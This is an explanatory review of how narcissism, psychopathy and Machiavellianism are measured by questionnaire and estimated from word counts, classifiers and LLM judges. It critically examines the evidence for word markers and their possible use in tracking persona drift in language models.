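# Measuring dark personality traits in language model outputs with word-based markers

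## Dark personality traits and the idea of reading them from words

The dark triad is a group of three related antisocial personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Psychologists usually measure these traits with questionnaires. Some researchers have also tried to detect them in people's writing by counting words, such as swear words, that people with the traits seem to use more often than others. The same method could be applied to text from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This could help their developers, who would like to know when a change in training has made a model more callous or manipulative.

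### The three traits

Narcissism, in this research, mostly means grandiosity, which is a sense of being superior to other people and a constant need for them to confirm it. One example is a colleague who steers every conversation back to a prize they once won and sulks when someone else gets the applause. Psychopathy combines a lack of concern for others with poor self-control. Someone who takes a friend's car on a whim, dents it, lies about the dent and feels no guilt is showing it on a small scale. Machiavellianism, named after the Renaissance political writer Niccolò Machiavelli, is patient, calculating manipulation. An example is an employee who befriends the boss's assistant months before a promotion round and keeps a private record of rivals' mistakes.

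Psychopaths and Machiavellians both use people, but on different timescales. Čopková and Šafár (2021) write in *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad* that Machiavellians are systematic, build alliances and protect their reputations, whereas psychopathy is associated with impulsiveness and a search for excitement. Narcissists want admiration more than material gain, and they often seem to believe their own boasts.

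Two of these words also name clinical conditions, but dark triad research concerns milder forms that occur in the general population. Paulhus (2014) writes in *Toward a Taxonomy of Dark Personalities* that people with such traits can get along and even flourish in ordinary workplaces. The traits are continuous, like height, so everybody falls somewhere on each scale and no natural line separates "narcissists" from the rest.

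### Measuring them by questionnaire

A common instrument is the Short Dark Triad (SD3), a 2014 questionnaire with 27 statements, nine for each trait. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One narcissism statement is that they know they are special because others keep telling them so. One Machiavellianism statement is about saving up information to use against people later, and one psychopathy statement is that revenge should be fast and unpleasant. For five of the statements, agreement indicates less of the trait, so the researcher reverses those answers before adding up the score. Agreeing that one is an average person, for example, lowers the narcissism score.

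In the version that Čopková and Šafár used, each trait score is the sum of nine answers, so it ranges from 9 to 45. Their 588 Slovak respondents were ordinary people, many recruited through universities. On psychopathy, men averaged about 22 and women about 17, both well above the minimum. Machiavellianism averages were higher, at 29 for men and 26 for women. Because ordinary people average scores like these, a middling score doesn't indicate anything sinister.

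All of these measures rely on self-report, which is a somewhat questionable way to measure manipulativeness because manipulative people may misrepresent themselves. As a modest check, the SD3's developers had 65 respondents each name an acquaintance, who then rated them on the same traits. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, but the acquaintances distinguished the traits less clearly than the respondents did. People whom acquaintances saw as psychopathic tended to score high on all three SD3 scales. That could matter for text analysis, since a reader of someone's writing is also judging from the outside.

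### Correlation, and how much the traits overlap

"Moderate" needs a number, and the usual one is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, a researcher first expresses each person's score on both measures as a distance from the average, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). Then r is the average product of the two distances:

r = (1/n) × Σ (z₁ × z₂)

Here n is the number of people, and z₁ and z₂ are one person's two distances. The result ranges from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A variant, written ρ, uses people's ranks instead of their raw scores.

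The square of r is the share of variance the two measures have in common, which researchers often call "variance explained". An r of .50 means 25%, an r of .30 means 9%, and an r of .10 means 1%.

If swearing correlates at r = .10 with psychopathy on the SD3, it explains 1% of the variance in psychopathy scores. In the Slovak sample, the standard deviation of psychopathy was between 5 and 6 points for each sex. Someone who swears one standard deviation more than average would then have an expected psychopathy score about half a point above average, on a scale that spans 36 points. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for swearing has about a 53% chance of being in the top half for psychopathy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. In a sample of thousands, such a correlation can be statistically beyond doubt and still be close to useless for judging any one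 person.

The correlations between the dark traits are much larger. Čopková and Šafár found ρ = .60 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, .40 between narcissism and psychopathy, and .37 between narcissism and Machiavellianism. In the SD3's original North American sample, the correlations were lower (.50, .34 and .18) but in the same order. The acquaintances' ratings correlated with the matching SD3 scores at .34 to .57.

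The three traits share callousness and a readiness to manipulate. In the Big Five, the standard model of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), this overlap looks largely like low agreeableness, a lack of warmth and consideration for others. Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues (2017) pooled the existing studies in *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* and found the dark triad tied mainly to agreeableness and to honesty-humility, a sixth trait in the rival HEXACO model. They questioned whether the three traits are distinct enough to deserve separate names.

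Narcissism fits least well with the other dark traits. In *Screening for Dark Personalities*, Paulhus and colleagues (2020) found that its strongest Big Five correlate was extraversion, while psychopathy and Machiavellianism correlated most strongly with low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. They also warned against studying one dark trait alone, because a researcher may then attribute an effect of psychopathy to narcissism. Likewise, a word that appears more often in narcissists' writing may be a sign of narcissism, of accompanying psychopathy, or of being outgoing.

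### A fourth trait, or a single core

Some researchers add everyday sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering at a level short of criminal cruelty, and call the four traits the dark tetrad. They argue that sadism shares the callousness of the other three but adds a pleasure in hurting that they lack. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) gave volunteers the chance to kill bugs in the laboratory, and people with high sadism scores took it more often than others.

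Other researchers instead look for one disposition beneath all the dark traits. They call it D, the dark factor of personality, and define it as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or provoking harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. They compare D to general intelligence, which is supposed to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. On this view, narcissism and sadism are specific forms of D.

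The dark triad is a mediocre proxy for D. In *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) estimated D from 16 dark traits in 1,676 members of a German online panel, then from 63,002 smaller combinations of the same traits. The common part of the dark triad correlated at .85 with the full D, slightly below the median of .86 for sets of three. Adding sadism left the correlation at .85, while the median for sets of four was .90. The likely cause was the SD3's narcissism scale, which measures wanting to be admired more than wanting rivals to fail.

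Some psychologists argue that the core doesn't need a new name because low honesty-humility or low agreeableness explains it better, according to *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026). Questionnaire designers have also divided the traits in different ways. The scale that Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues gave to Reddit users in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) treats calculating psychopathy and Machiavellianism as one trait and splits narcissism into entitlement and rage. So two studies of "psychopathy" and language may be measuring slightly different things.

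### Why words might carry personality

A word marker is a countable feature of text, such as the share of swear words, that researchers take as a sign of a psychological trait. For markers to work, a person's word use has to be fairly stable across days and topics, and it has to correlate with a criterion, which is an independent measure of the trait. In this field the criterion is nearly always a questionnaire.

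James Pennebaker, the psychologist most closely associated with this approach, and a co-author tested both requirements in 1999. To test stability, they analyzed diaries from 15 patients in addiction treatment, daily assignments from 35 students and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists, and found that more than 36 language features were reasonably consistent. They then compared the writing of more than 1,200 students with the students' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Word use was modestly related to personality, but the comparison did not include dark traits.

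Function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions, are some of the most interesting candidates for markers of personality. Pennebaker, Mehl and Niederhoffer (2003), in *Psychological Aspects of Natural Language Use*, reviewed evidence that they reflect emotional state, social identity and thinking style. English has fewer than 200 common function words, but they make up over half of all the words people use, so they are easy to measure in short texts. In 500 words drawn at random from Facebook posts, Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis*, counted 56 pronouns but only 11 words for negative emotions. People also choose function words without much thought, so a writer who is careful to sound kind will probably not pay attention to their pronouns. These are good reasons to study pronouns, but they are not yet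 evidence that pronouns reveal callousness.

### Fixed dictionaries and learned vocabularies

The standard tool for counting is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, whose current version has more than 100 built-in dictionaries. Each is a list of words and word stems that the developers have assigned to a category, such as anger or affiliation. The program compares every word of a text with the lists and reports the percentage that falls into each category:

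category score = 100 × (matching words ÷ all words)

In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words scores 5.0% and 1.0% in those categories. A word can count in several categories. Every anger word also counts as a negative-emotion word, so the anger and negative-emotion scores are not independent evidence.

LIWC counts words without interpreting the text, so it counts "mad" as anger even when the writer is mad about jazz. Its developers argue that such errors tend to average out, because a happy writer will use other happy words too and few angry ones. That works only if there is enough text. The developers advise scepticism about anything shorter than 25 to 50 words. In a 50-word reply, a single swear word raises the swearing score by two percentage points.

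A fixed dictionary reflects its creators' theory about which words belong together. Researchers can instead use data to find the words, without deciding in advance which ones are narcissistic. This is called the "open vocabulary" approach. One such method, differential language analysis, starts with texts from many people who have also filled in a questionnaire. It computes how often each person uses each word, phrase or topic, correlates those frequencies with the trait scores, and keeps the features whose correlations are too strong to attribute to chance. The topics come from another algorithm, which groups words that tend to appear in the same texts.

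Eichstaedt and colleagues applied three dictionary programs and two open-vocabulary methods to the Facebook updates of 65,896 people who had also completed surveys. The results for gender, age and the Big Five were fairly consistent across methods. LIWC gave the most concise summary, while the open-vocabulary methods found more specific patterns and handled words with several meanings better. But open-vocabulary methods also learn patterns peculiar to the training sample, such as the fashions and preoccupations of Facebook users at the time. A dictionary is easier to apply to a new kind of text, although its categories may not mean the same thing there.

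Either kind of feature can go into a text-derived score, an estimate of a trait from text alone.

### The question for language models

A model's persona is the character it shows across its answers, which might be patient or curt, candid or flattering. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a company's past exchanges with its customers. It can change the persona in ways nobody intended, which is called persona drift. Developers can look for signs of drift in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

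Outside testers who use a model through a website or a paid interface usually see only its answers, unless the developer has published the model's parameters so that anyone can run it. Text measures are useful to developers too. Counting words in a hundred thousand answers costs almost nothing, whereas having people or a second model read them all takes time and money. If words from a few categories reliably became more frequent whenever a model became more callous, counting them would give developers an inexpensive warning.

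Researchers can compare the word counts in people's writing with their questionnaire scores, and those scores with what acquaintances think of them. For models, these relationships have to be established separately, starting with what a high score on the SD3 would mean. No published study appears to have validated dark-trait word markers on text written by models, so any case for using them has to rest on research on people and related work on models. If a fine-tuned model starts to swear more, its character may have changed, or it may only have picked up the style of its new training data.

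## How a text is turned into a dark-trait score

To turn LIWC's category percentages into a dark-trait score, the researcher has to compare each percentage with a reference sample and then combine several categories into one number. Most of the judgement goes into combining the categories, since the counting is mechanical.

### From words to standard scores

The best-documented dark triad formulas rely on the 2015 version of LIWC, which has a dictionary of almost 6,400 words, stems and emoticons. The word "cried" counts towards five categories: sadness, negative emotion, overall emotion, verbs and past focus. According to *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015), groups of four to eight judges rated each candidate word, and a majority had to agree that it belonged in a category. The word lists change between versions, so the scores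 do too. Swear-word rates from the 2007 and 2015 dictionaries correlate at .89, and rates of future-focused words at only .63.

A percentage means little until there is something to compare it with. Negative-emotion words make up 1.84% of an average text and swear words 0.21%, so a rate of 2% is ordinary for one category and very high for the other. Standardising puts them on the same scale:

z = (rate in this text − mean rate in the reference sample) ÷ standard deviation in the reference sample

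Those averages come from six kinds of text, including novels, tweets and recorded speech, and word use varies widely among them. Swear words make up 0.49% of the words on Twitter and 0.02% in the *New York Times*. "I", "me" and "mine" make up 0.63% of the words in the *Times* and 8.66% in essays about emotional experiences. A blogger could therefore look self-absorbed when compared with journalists but not when compared with the essayists.

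The last step is usually a weighted sum, with positive weights for categories associated with higher levels of the trait and negative weights for those associated with lower levels. The weights can come from theory, or a computer can fit them to texts whose authors' traits are known.

### Three published formulas

Borghi and Ratcharak (2025), in *Deceptive Minds in Digital Spaces*, used theory-based formulas to study fake product reviews. They took them from Yousaf and Kim's *Dark personalities and online reviews* (2023):

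Machiavellianism = Swear Words + Negative Emotions + 1/(1 + Positive Emotions) + 1/(1 + log(WordCount))

Narcissism = 2nd Person Pronouns + Swear Words + log(WordCount) + 1/(1 + Anxiety) + 1/(1 + Tentative) + 1/(1 + Perceptual Processes)

Psychopathy = Past Focus + Swear Words + Discrepancy + Anger + 1/(1 + 1st Person Singular Pronouns) + 1/(1 + Present Focus)

The ranges of the published scores fit raw LIWC percentages and natural logarithms, so the formulas appear to skip standardisation.

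The rationale for each term comes from earlier studies of people. In the Machiavellianism formula, swearing, more negative emotion and less positive emotion stand for cynicism and distrust. Shorter texts score higher because Machiavellians supposedly adjust their style to the social situation and end up writing less. Narcissists, on this account, say "you" to engage an audience whose admiration they want. They also swear, write at length, and avoid words that express worry ("fearful"), hesitation ("maybe") or perception ("heard"). Psychopaths dwell on the past in a detached way, often to justify what they did, and use more angry words, swear words and "discrepancy" words such as "should" and "would". They supposedly use "I" and the present tense less.

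The formulas don't reflect these ideas very well. A term of the form 1/(1 + x) can never exceed 1, whereas a raw percentage can reach 10 or 20. The psychopathy score therefore rises by less than 0.08 if a writer's present-focus words fall from 10% to 5%, but by 5 if past-focus words rise by five percentage points. Text length accounts for much of the narcissism score. Across the 21,000 reviews in the study, the logarithm of the word count averaged 3.93, and the whole narcissism score averaged 6.81.

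Borghi and Ratcharak applied the formulas to Amazon reviews, half labeled fake and half genuine. They had no information about the reviewers and did not check the scores against any measure of personality. As they had predicted for all three traits, higher Machiavellianism scores went with higher odds that a review was fake (about 4.6% per point, with other features of the review held constant), while higher narcissism and psychopathy scores went with slightly lower odds. But adding the three scores to their statistical model barely improved its fit (from 0.292 to 0.294 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and faking a review is at best an indirect sign of character. Borghi and Ratcharak call for tests against independent measures, such as ratings by third parties. Cerulli and colleagues later ran such a test with questionnaires on Reddit users and found no significant correlations after correcting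 for the number of comparisons.

The correlations among the three scores are another reason for doubt. The dark traits overlap substantially on questionnaires, but in the Amazon reviews the narcissism and psychopathy scores correlated at −.01, and Machiavellianism and psychopathy at .24, even though all three formulas share the swearing term. The Machiavellianism score correlated much more strongly with LIWC's measure of upbeat tone, at −.65, so it seems to largely measure negative tone.

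### A worked example

Here is an invented note of exactly 50 words, so that each word is worth two percentage points:

> A week ago I talked to your boss about the bad coffee. He was angry, but he did nothing, as you said he would. Then I heard you had the damn machine in your office. Nice. Maybe the boss had no idea. He has now, and the machine is mine.

The results below come from a hand count, and the program might classify a word or two differently. The reference means are averages over the six kinds of text.

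| Category | Matching words | Share of text | Reference mean | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words | damn | 2% | 0.21% | 4.8 |
| Negative emotion | bad, angry, damn | 6% | 1.84% | 3.8 |
| Anger | angry, damn | 4% | 0.54% | 5.9 |
| Anxiety | none | 0% | 0.31% | −1.0 |
| Positive emotion | nice | 2% | 3.67% | −1.0 |
| Second person | your, you, you, your | 8% | 1.70% | 4.7 |
| First person singular | I, I, mine | 6% | 4.99% | 0.4 |
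| Past focus | ago, talked, was, did, said, heard, had, had | 16% | 4.64% | 5.5 |
| Present focus | has, now, is | 6% | 9.96% | −1.4 |
| Discrepancy | would | 2% | 1.44% | 0.7 |
| Tentative | maybe | 2% | 2.52% | −0.5 |
| Perception | heard | 2% | 2.70% | −0.6 |

The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so the raw percentages give:

Machiavellianism = 2 + 6 + 1/3 + 1/4.91 = 8.54

Narcissism = 8 + 2 + 3.91 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 15.58

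Psychopathy = 16 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 1/7 + 1/7 = 24.29

This mildly devious note scores 3.4 standard deviations above the Amazon review average on Machiavellianism, 4.4 on narcissism and 4.1 on psychopathy. Most of the psychopathy score comes from telling a story in the past tense, and half of the narcissism score comes from addressing the reader as "you".

Changing "damn" to "big" cuts the Machiavellianism score from 8.54 to 4.54, because the formula counts "damn" as both swearing and negative emotion. The note would then score 1.4 standard deviations above average instead of 3.4.

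### What the count misses

The sarcastic "Nice" is probably the most Machiavellian word in the note, but it lowers the Machiavellianism score by 0.67 points because LIWC counts it as positive emotion. Negation causes the same kind of error. LIWC, unlike some rival programs, does not check for negation, so if the boss "was not angry", "angry" would still count as anger.

The program counts every word as the author's own, including quotations. If someone quotes an abusive message to complain about it, the abuser's swear words count toward that person's swearing rate. Researchers can remove quotations first. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury*, which analysed 66,786 online posts, did this and also dropped every text shorter than 25 words. Removing quotations doesn't help with paraphrase, though, or with a novelist who writes dialogue for a villain.

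The effect of topic is harder to remove. "Kill" is on LIWC's anger list, so a reviewer of crime novels will look angrier than a reviewer of cookbooks. Genre also affects scores, even through function words. Putting the average word rates for each genre into the psychopathy formula gives about 9.5 for novels, 6.2 for the *New York Times* and 5.8 for Twitter. These differences seem unlikely to reflect how psychopathic the writers are. Novels score higher because novelists write a lot in the past tense.

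A program returns the same count every time for a given text, which makes it reliable in the narrow sense. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online datasets?*, point out that such reliability can be in tension with validity, meaning whether the count measures what the researcher intends.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect dictionary would give a noisy rate, because a text is only a sample of what its author might have written. If each word were an independent draw, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be:

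SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of words. For a category at 5% in a 1,000-word text, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points, so samples from the same author would mostly fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the error takes four times as much text. In a 50-word text, the error is 3.1 points, more than half of the rate itself. The error is larger relative to the rate for rare categories. At the average rate, 1,000 words contain about two swear words, and the standard error is around two-thirds of the rate.

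In practice the error is larger, because words are not independent. Someone describing a quarrel will use several anger words in a row, then perhaps none for pages. If this clustering doubles the variance, the standard error in the 1,000-word example rises from 0.69 to 0.97 points. The error is larger still for a difference between two texts, such as one model's answers before and after training.

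The note's short length also explains some of the extreme values in the table. The reference texts were much longer, averaging about 3,200 words for blogs and 660 for each person's collected tweets. A 50-word text with no swear words has a swearing rate of 0%, and a single swear word raises it to 2%, almost five standard deviations above the mean of 0.21%. The Amazon reviews had the same problem, with a typical length of about 50 words and a minimum of five.

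### Learning the weights from labelled texts

Researchers can train a classifier on labelled examples instead of choosing categories and weights by hand. One common method gives each word in a text a number that rises with how often the word occurs there and falls with the number of other texts that contain it, so "the" gets a low number and "covert" a high one. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the two labelled groups of texts.

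A language model can also turn a whole passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Because the model processes words in context, an embedding can reflect the difference between "angry" and "not angry". But the individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so it is hard to find out why the classifier reached its decision.

*Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Its target was the clinical disorder, which is more severe than the narcissism the SD3 measures. Two psychiatrists divided 966 posts from a Reddit forum about narcissism between them and labelled them using the diagnostic criteria. They counted a post as positive if the poster showed signs of pathological grandiosity, claimed to have narcissistic traits or had a diagnosis. Of the 185 positive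 posts, 123 were labelled as claiming narcissistic traits and only 53 as showing signs of grandiosity in the post itself. On a subset of 30 posts, agreement on who was positive was good (κ = .75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But nobody interviewed the posters or gave them a questionnaire, so the classifiers learned to predict a psychiatrist's reading of a post, which often depended on what the posters said about themselves.

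When the other posts came from unrelated forums, the best classifiers were almost perfect, but they could have achieved this just by recognising the topic. The harder test used only posts from the narcissism forum, half of them positive. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are truly positive with the share of positive posts that the classifier finds. The best embedding classifier scored 0.89, and a word-frequency baseline scored 0.67.

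This advantage may be real, but the test set had only 74 posts. The researchers also hadn't kept usernames, so posts by the same person could be in both the training and test sets, and a classifier could score higher by recognising that person's style.

It is also unclear what the classifiers detected. Removing words such as "narcissism" and "diagnose" reduced F1 by only a few percent on average, so they were not just matching keywords. In the harder test, though, the words that made the word-frequency baseline more likely to assign a positive label included "afraid", "hurt" and "aware", which seem closer to distress and self-recognition than to grandiosity. Content features alone classified 81% of these posts correctly, compared with 68% for style features such as punctuation and parts of speech. This fits poorly with the idea that personality shows mainly in the small words people choose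 without thinking.

The balanced test also makes the classifier look more reliable than it would be in practice. If 3% of authors had the disorder, as might be the case in the general population, about four out of five flagged posts would be false alarms at the same error rates.

### Asking a language model to rate the author

The newest method is to give the text to a language model, called an LLM judge, and ask what the author is like. *LEX-EC* (2026) uses prompts that describe the model as an expert in inferring Big Five traits from text and request a classification in a fixed format. An LLM judge needs no dictionary or training set, and a good one should detect that the "Nice" in the coffee-machine note is sarcastic.

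*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly treats personality ratings of a text as estimates of perceived personality, not as direct measurements. Such ratings may be good enough for studying how a text comes across to readers, but they are a weaker basis for conclusions about its author.

Most tests of how well judges recover an author's own traits concern the Big Five. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and four smaller models and describes the problem as unresolved. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models predicted people's questionnaire answers from conversations. For agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to the dark core, the best model came within one point of the person's answer 89% of the time, but always guessing the middle of a five-point scale would also be within one point of every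 answer except the two extremes. After correction for chance, the best agreement was only about .01.

Judges' explanations also don't reliably show whether their ratings are accurate. *LEX-EC* includes a case where the model rated a student's self-introduction correctly but justified the rating by citing the topics the student mentioned.

Judges do better at telling blatant cases apart. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of model-written passages that GPT-4.1-mini had already scored for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They agreed with the judge about which passage showed more of the trait in 91% of pairs, and in 93% and 97% of the pairs for evil. However, every pair combined a passage the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70, so the test included no close calls.

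## Which words go with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in people

Formulas like Yousaf and Kim's depend on earlier findings about which words people with dark traits use unusually often or rarely. Most of those findings come from small samples, and many have not replicated. The link between narcissism and its best-known marker almost disappeared in a larger study, and the link between psychopathy and one of its markers reversed. Swearing has replicated better than most markers, though mainly in everyday messages and in people's own reports of how they talk.

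### Narcissism and the word "I"

Narcissists seem likely to say "I" a lot, because people preoccupied with themselves should talk about themselves, and that is hard to do in English without "I", "me" and "my". Even a narcissist trying to sound modest might accidentally use these words too often.

Raskin and Shaw (1988), in *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns*, asked 24 men and 24 women to talk for about five minutes on any topic, then counted the pronouns in the transcripts. People who scored higher on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire, tended to use more first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me") and fewer first-person plural ones ("we", "us"). Their scores were unrelated to their use of "you" or "they". The pattern also looked specific to narcissism, since extraversion, neuroticism and people's sense of control over their lives were unrelated to their pronoun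 use.

The idea spread beyond psychology. In the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin's *The Language of Psychopaths* (2012), psychologists and former investigators told police officers that a narcissist's speech should contain a higher percentage of "I", "me" and "my" than other people's. *Could this really be the end?* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, complains about commentators who believed in such counts and about psychologists who used pronouns in song lyrics to argue that young people were becoming more narcissistic.

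Forty-eight people are too few to support such a general claim. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about .28 to pass the usual significance test, so any result that passes will look moderately strong even if the true correlation is tiny.

Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, tested the idea on 4,811 people, a hundred times as many. Five laboratories contributed data in English and German, using five measures of narcissism. The overall correlation between narcissism and first-person singular pronouns was .01 (95% confidence interval −.02 to .04), which an erratum corrected from .02. Even at the top of that interval, the two would share less than 0.2% of their variance.

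Carey and colleagues also compared public with private tasks, and personal with impersonal ones, in case narcissists say "I" more only when they have an audience or are discussing their own identity. They analysed the different forms of the pronoun, such as "me" and "my", separately too, and found no link with narcissism in any of these analyses. They reported only on singular pronouns, so their result doesn't directly address the finding that narcissists say "we" less.

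In *Research debunks belief about narcissism* (2015), Carey said that laypeople and scientists had widely assumed a link between narcissism and saying "I", although the evidence for it was sparse and inconsistent. The assumption probably failed because people use "I" for too many purposes. The apology "I'm sorry, I think I broke it" contains three uses of "I", while the boast "I won" contains one. A narcissist can also boast without the word, as in "You won't find a better lawyer in this city." Counting pronouns measures how often speakers mention themselves, but not whether they do so with pride or shame.

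Unhappiness seems to make people say "I" more than vanity does. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (2017) pooled 21 correlations from 3,758 people, including many unpublished ones, and found an r of .13 between depression and saying "I". Social position may matter too. A reader's comment under the Language Log post quotes a researcher in *Scientific American* who found that the higher-status person in a conversation says "I" less. If narcissists act as if they had high status, they could say "I" less as well.

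Carey and colleagues point out that people still strongly associate "I" with narcissism. A human rater could therefore easily score a text too high for narcissism because it uses "I" often, just as a formula that counts pronouns would.

### The weak markers that remain for narcissism

Holtzman, Vazire and Mehl (2010), in *Sounds like a narcissist*, used recorders to sample people's daily lives and found that narcissists behaved in more extraverted and less agreeable ways than others, and skipped class more. So narcissists' words could still differ in some way that the pronoun studies missed.

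*Linguistic Markers of Grandiose Narcissism* (Holtzman, Tackman and colleagues, 2019) used LIWC to study how narcissism relates to word use in 15 samples with 4,941 people in total. More narcissistic people used slightly more sports words, second-person pronouns and swear words. They used slightly fewer words about anxiety, fewer tentative words such as "maybe", and fewer words about seeing, hearing and other kinds of perception. All these correlations were weaker than .10.

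Some correlations were much weaker. Hogan Assessments' *You Might Be a Narcissist If…*, a blog post by a company that sells personality tests, reports correlations with narcissism of .032 for swearing and .031 for sexual words. At .032, someone who swears more than average has about a 51% chance of being more narcissistic than average. This is weak support for the post's suggestion that someone you hear swearing down the hallway at work might be a narcissist.

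The direction of these effects makes sense, since swearing fits with low agreeableness and a lack of worried or hesitant words fits with confidence. But that means the markers could reflect extraversion or assertiveness as much as narcissism. The link with sports words may reflect gender, since men tend to score higher on narcissism and may also write more about sport.

Some of these markers could be chance findings. They are the strongest of the dozens of categories that LIWC reports, and in a sample of almost 5,000 any correlation above about .03 passes an uncorrected significance test. Out of 80 categories unrelated to narcissism, about four would pass by chance. The study also isn't independent of the pronoun research. All nine people who wrote the 2015 paper contributed to this study, and the two samples are so similar in size that they probably overlap heavily.

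Yousaf and Kim's narcissism formula uses all of these markers except sports words. Even if all six correlated with narcissism at .10 and were unrelated to one another, together they would explain only 6% of its variance.

### Psychopathy in murderers' interviews

The best-known study of psychopathic language, *Hungry like the wolf* (Hancock, Woodworth and Porter, 2013), compared interviews with 14 psychopathic and 38 other homicide offenders. The researchers identified the psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a trained assessor rates a person's character and history. According to tutor2u's *Hancock et al. (2011)*, a set of study notes on the paper, all 52 were men in Canada who had admitted their crime. Interviewers who didn't know the men's psychopathy scores asked them to describe the killing in as much detail as possible. The interviews lasted about 25 minutes and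 yielded an average of more than 2,000 words per man.

The researchers then used a program called Wmatrix, which labels every word by its part of speech and subject matter. The psychopathic men used more conjunctions that introduce reasons, such as "because" and "since". They used about twice as many words for bodily and material needs, such as food, drink and money, and fewer words about family and religion. They also said "uh" and "um" more often, and used more past-tense and fewer present-tense verbs. Hancock, Woodworth and Porter took these differences as a sign that psychopaths see the world in terms of what they can get from it and feel detached from what they did.

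However, some of these words may reflect the crime more than the character of the criminal. The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin article quotes a psychopath's account of a murder, which describes a day of beer, whiskey, a swim, sex in a car and a trip to get more drink and drugs. Anyone who described that day accurately would use many words for bodily needs. The researchers matched the two groups on age and type of murder, which reduces this problem, but two murders in the same legal category can still involve very different events.

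The evidence that psychopaths' language was less emotionally intense and less pleasant is also weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the tutor2u notes, the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, and the effect appeared only in a further analysis.

### Retests with other offenders

Words for material needs have been the most consistent of these markers among offenders. Pitchford and Arnell (2019), in *Speech of Young Offenders as a Function of Their Psychopathic Tendencies*, analysed interviews with 26 young men in Canadian custody for violent offences. Money words made up 0.44% of speech in the half with higher psychopathy scores and 0.20% in the half with lower scores.

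Wmatrix tests differences like this with a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = 2 × Σ O × ln(O ÷ E)

For each group, O is the number of times its members used the words, and E is the number expected if both groups used them at the same rate. The higher-scoring men used 231 money words and the others used 106. Equal rates would have given about 166 and 171, so the ratio is about 51, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level.

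This result is weaker than it sounds because the test treats every word as separate evidence, and there were only 13 men in each half. One man who talked at length about selling drugs could account for much of the difference. The paper's figures also don't quite match. Its percentages imply that each half spoke about 53,000 words, but its text gives totals of 55,522 and 42,355. If the totals in the text are right, the difference for money is still significant, but a smaller difference for food is not.

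Bowman, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *The narrative language of youth offenders with callous and unemotional traits*, studied 130 male offenders and non-offenders aged 13 to 20. They told stories about their own lives and answered a questionnaire about callous and unemotional traits, which are close to the emotional side of psychopathy. Callous offenders used more words for bodily needs than other offenders. Among the non-offenders, callousness was not associated with any of the language features.

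The results for conjunctions were worse. The murderers' frequent use of "because" seemed to fit people who see violence as a means to an end. But Bowman and colleagues found that callous young offenders used fewer such conjunctions, and interpreted this as less cohesive speech, which other researchers also associate with psychopathy. Conjunctions aren't much use as a marker if both more and fewer of them count as signs of psychopathy.

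The association between hesitations and psychopathy also changed direction. In Pitchford and Arnell's sample, "uh" and "um" made up 0.9% of the words in the more psychopathic half and 2.1% in the less psychopathic half, and their use correlated at −.51 with psychopathy scores. The result depends on which fillers one counts, because the more psychopathic men said "like" more often.

Sokolov and Logan (2018), in *Motivated Manipulators?*, found almost the same correlation for "uh" and "um" (−.52) in young offenders. Both teams drew on interviews from the same earlier project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the interviews were independent. They explained the result in opposite ways. Sokolov and Logan had predicted that psychopathic prisoners would be more fluent because they had an incentive to make a good impression. Pitchford and Arnell argued that the prisoners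 had nothing to gain from the interviews, so the psychopathic ones didn't bother to monitor their speech.

Sokolov and Logan also recorded students telling stories alone into a microphone, and psychopathy made no difference to how often the students said "uh" and "um". They suggest that language production depends on how hard the task is and how motivated the speaker is. That could reconcile the studies, since describing a murder at length is probably harder than answering an interviewer's questions. But it would also mean that nobody can interpret a count of hesitations without knowing what the speaker was trying to do.

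Findings about emotional language also conflict. *The Linguistic Output of Psychopathic Offenders During a PCL-R Interview* (Le, Hare and colleagues, 2017) compared 21 psychopathic offenders with 45 others and found that the psychopaths expressed less emotion. Sokolov and Logan found that psychopathy among the young offenders went with more emotional words (.43), including words for anger (.49) and fear (.42).

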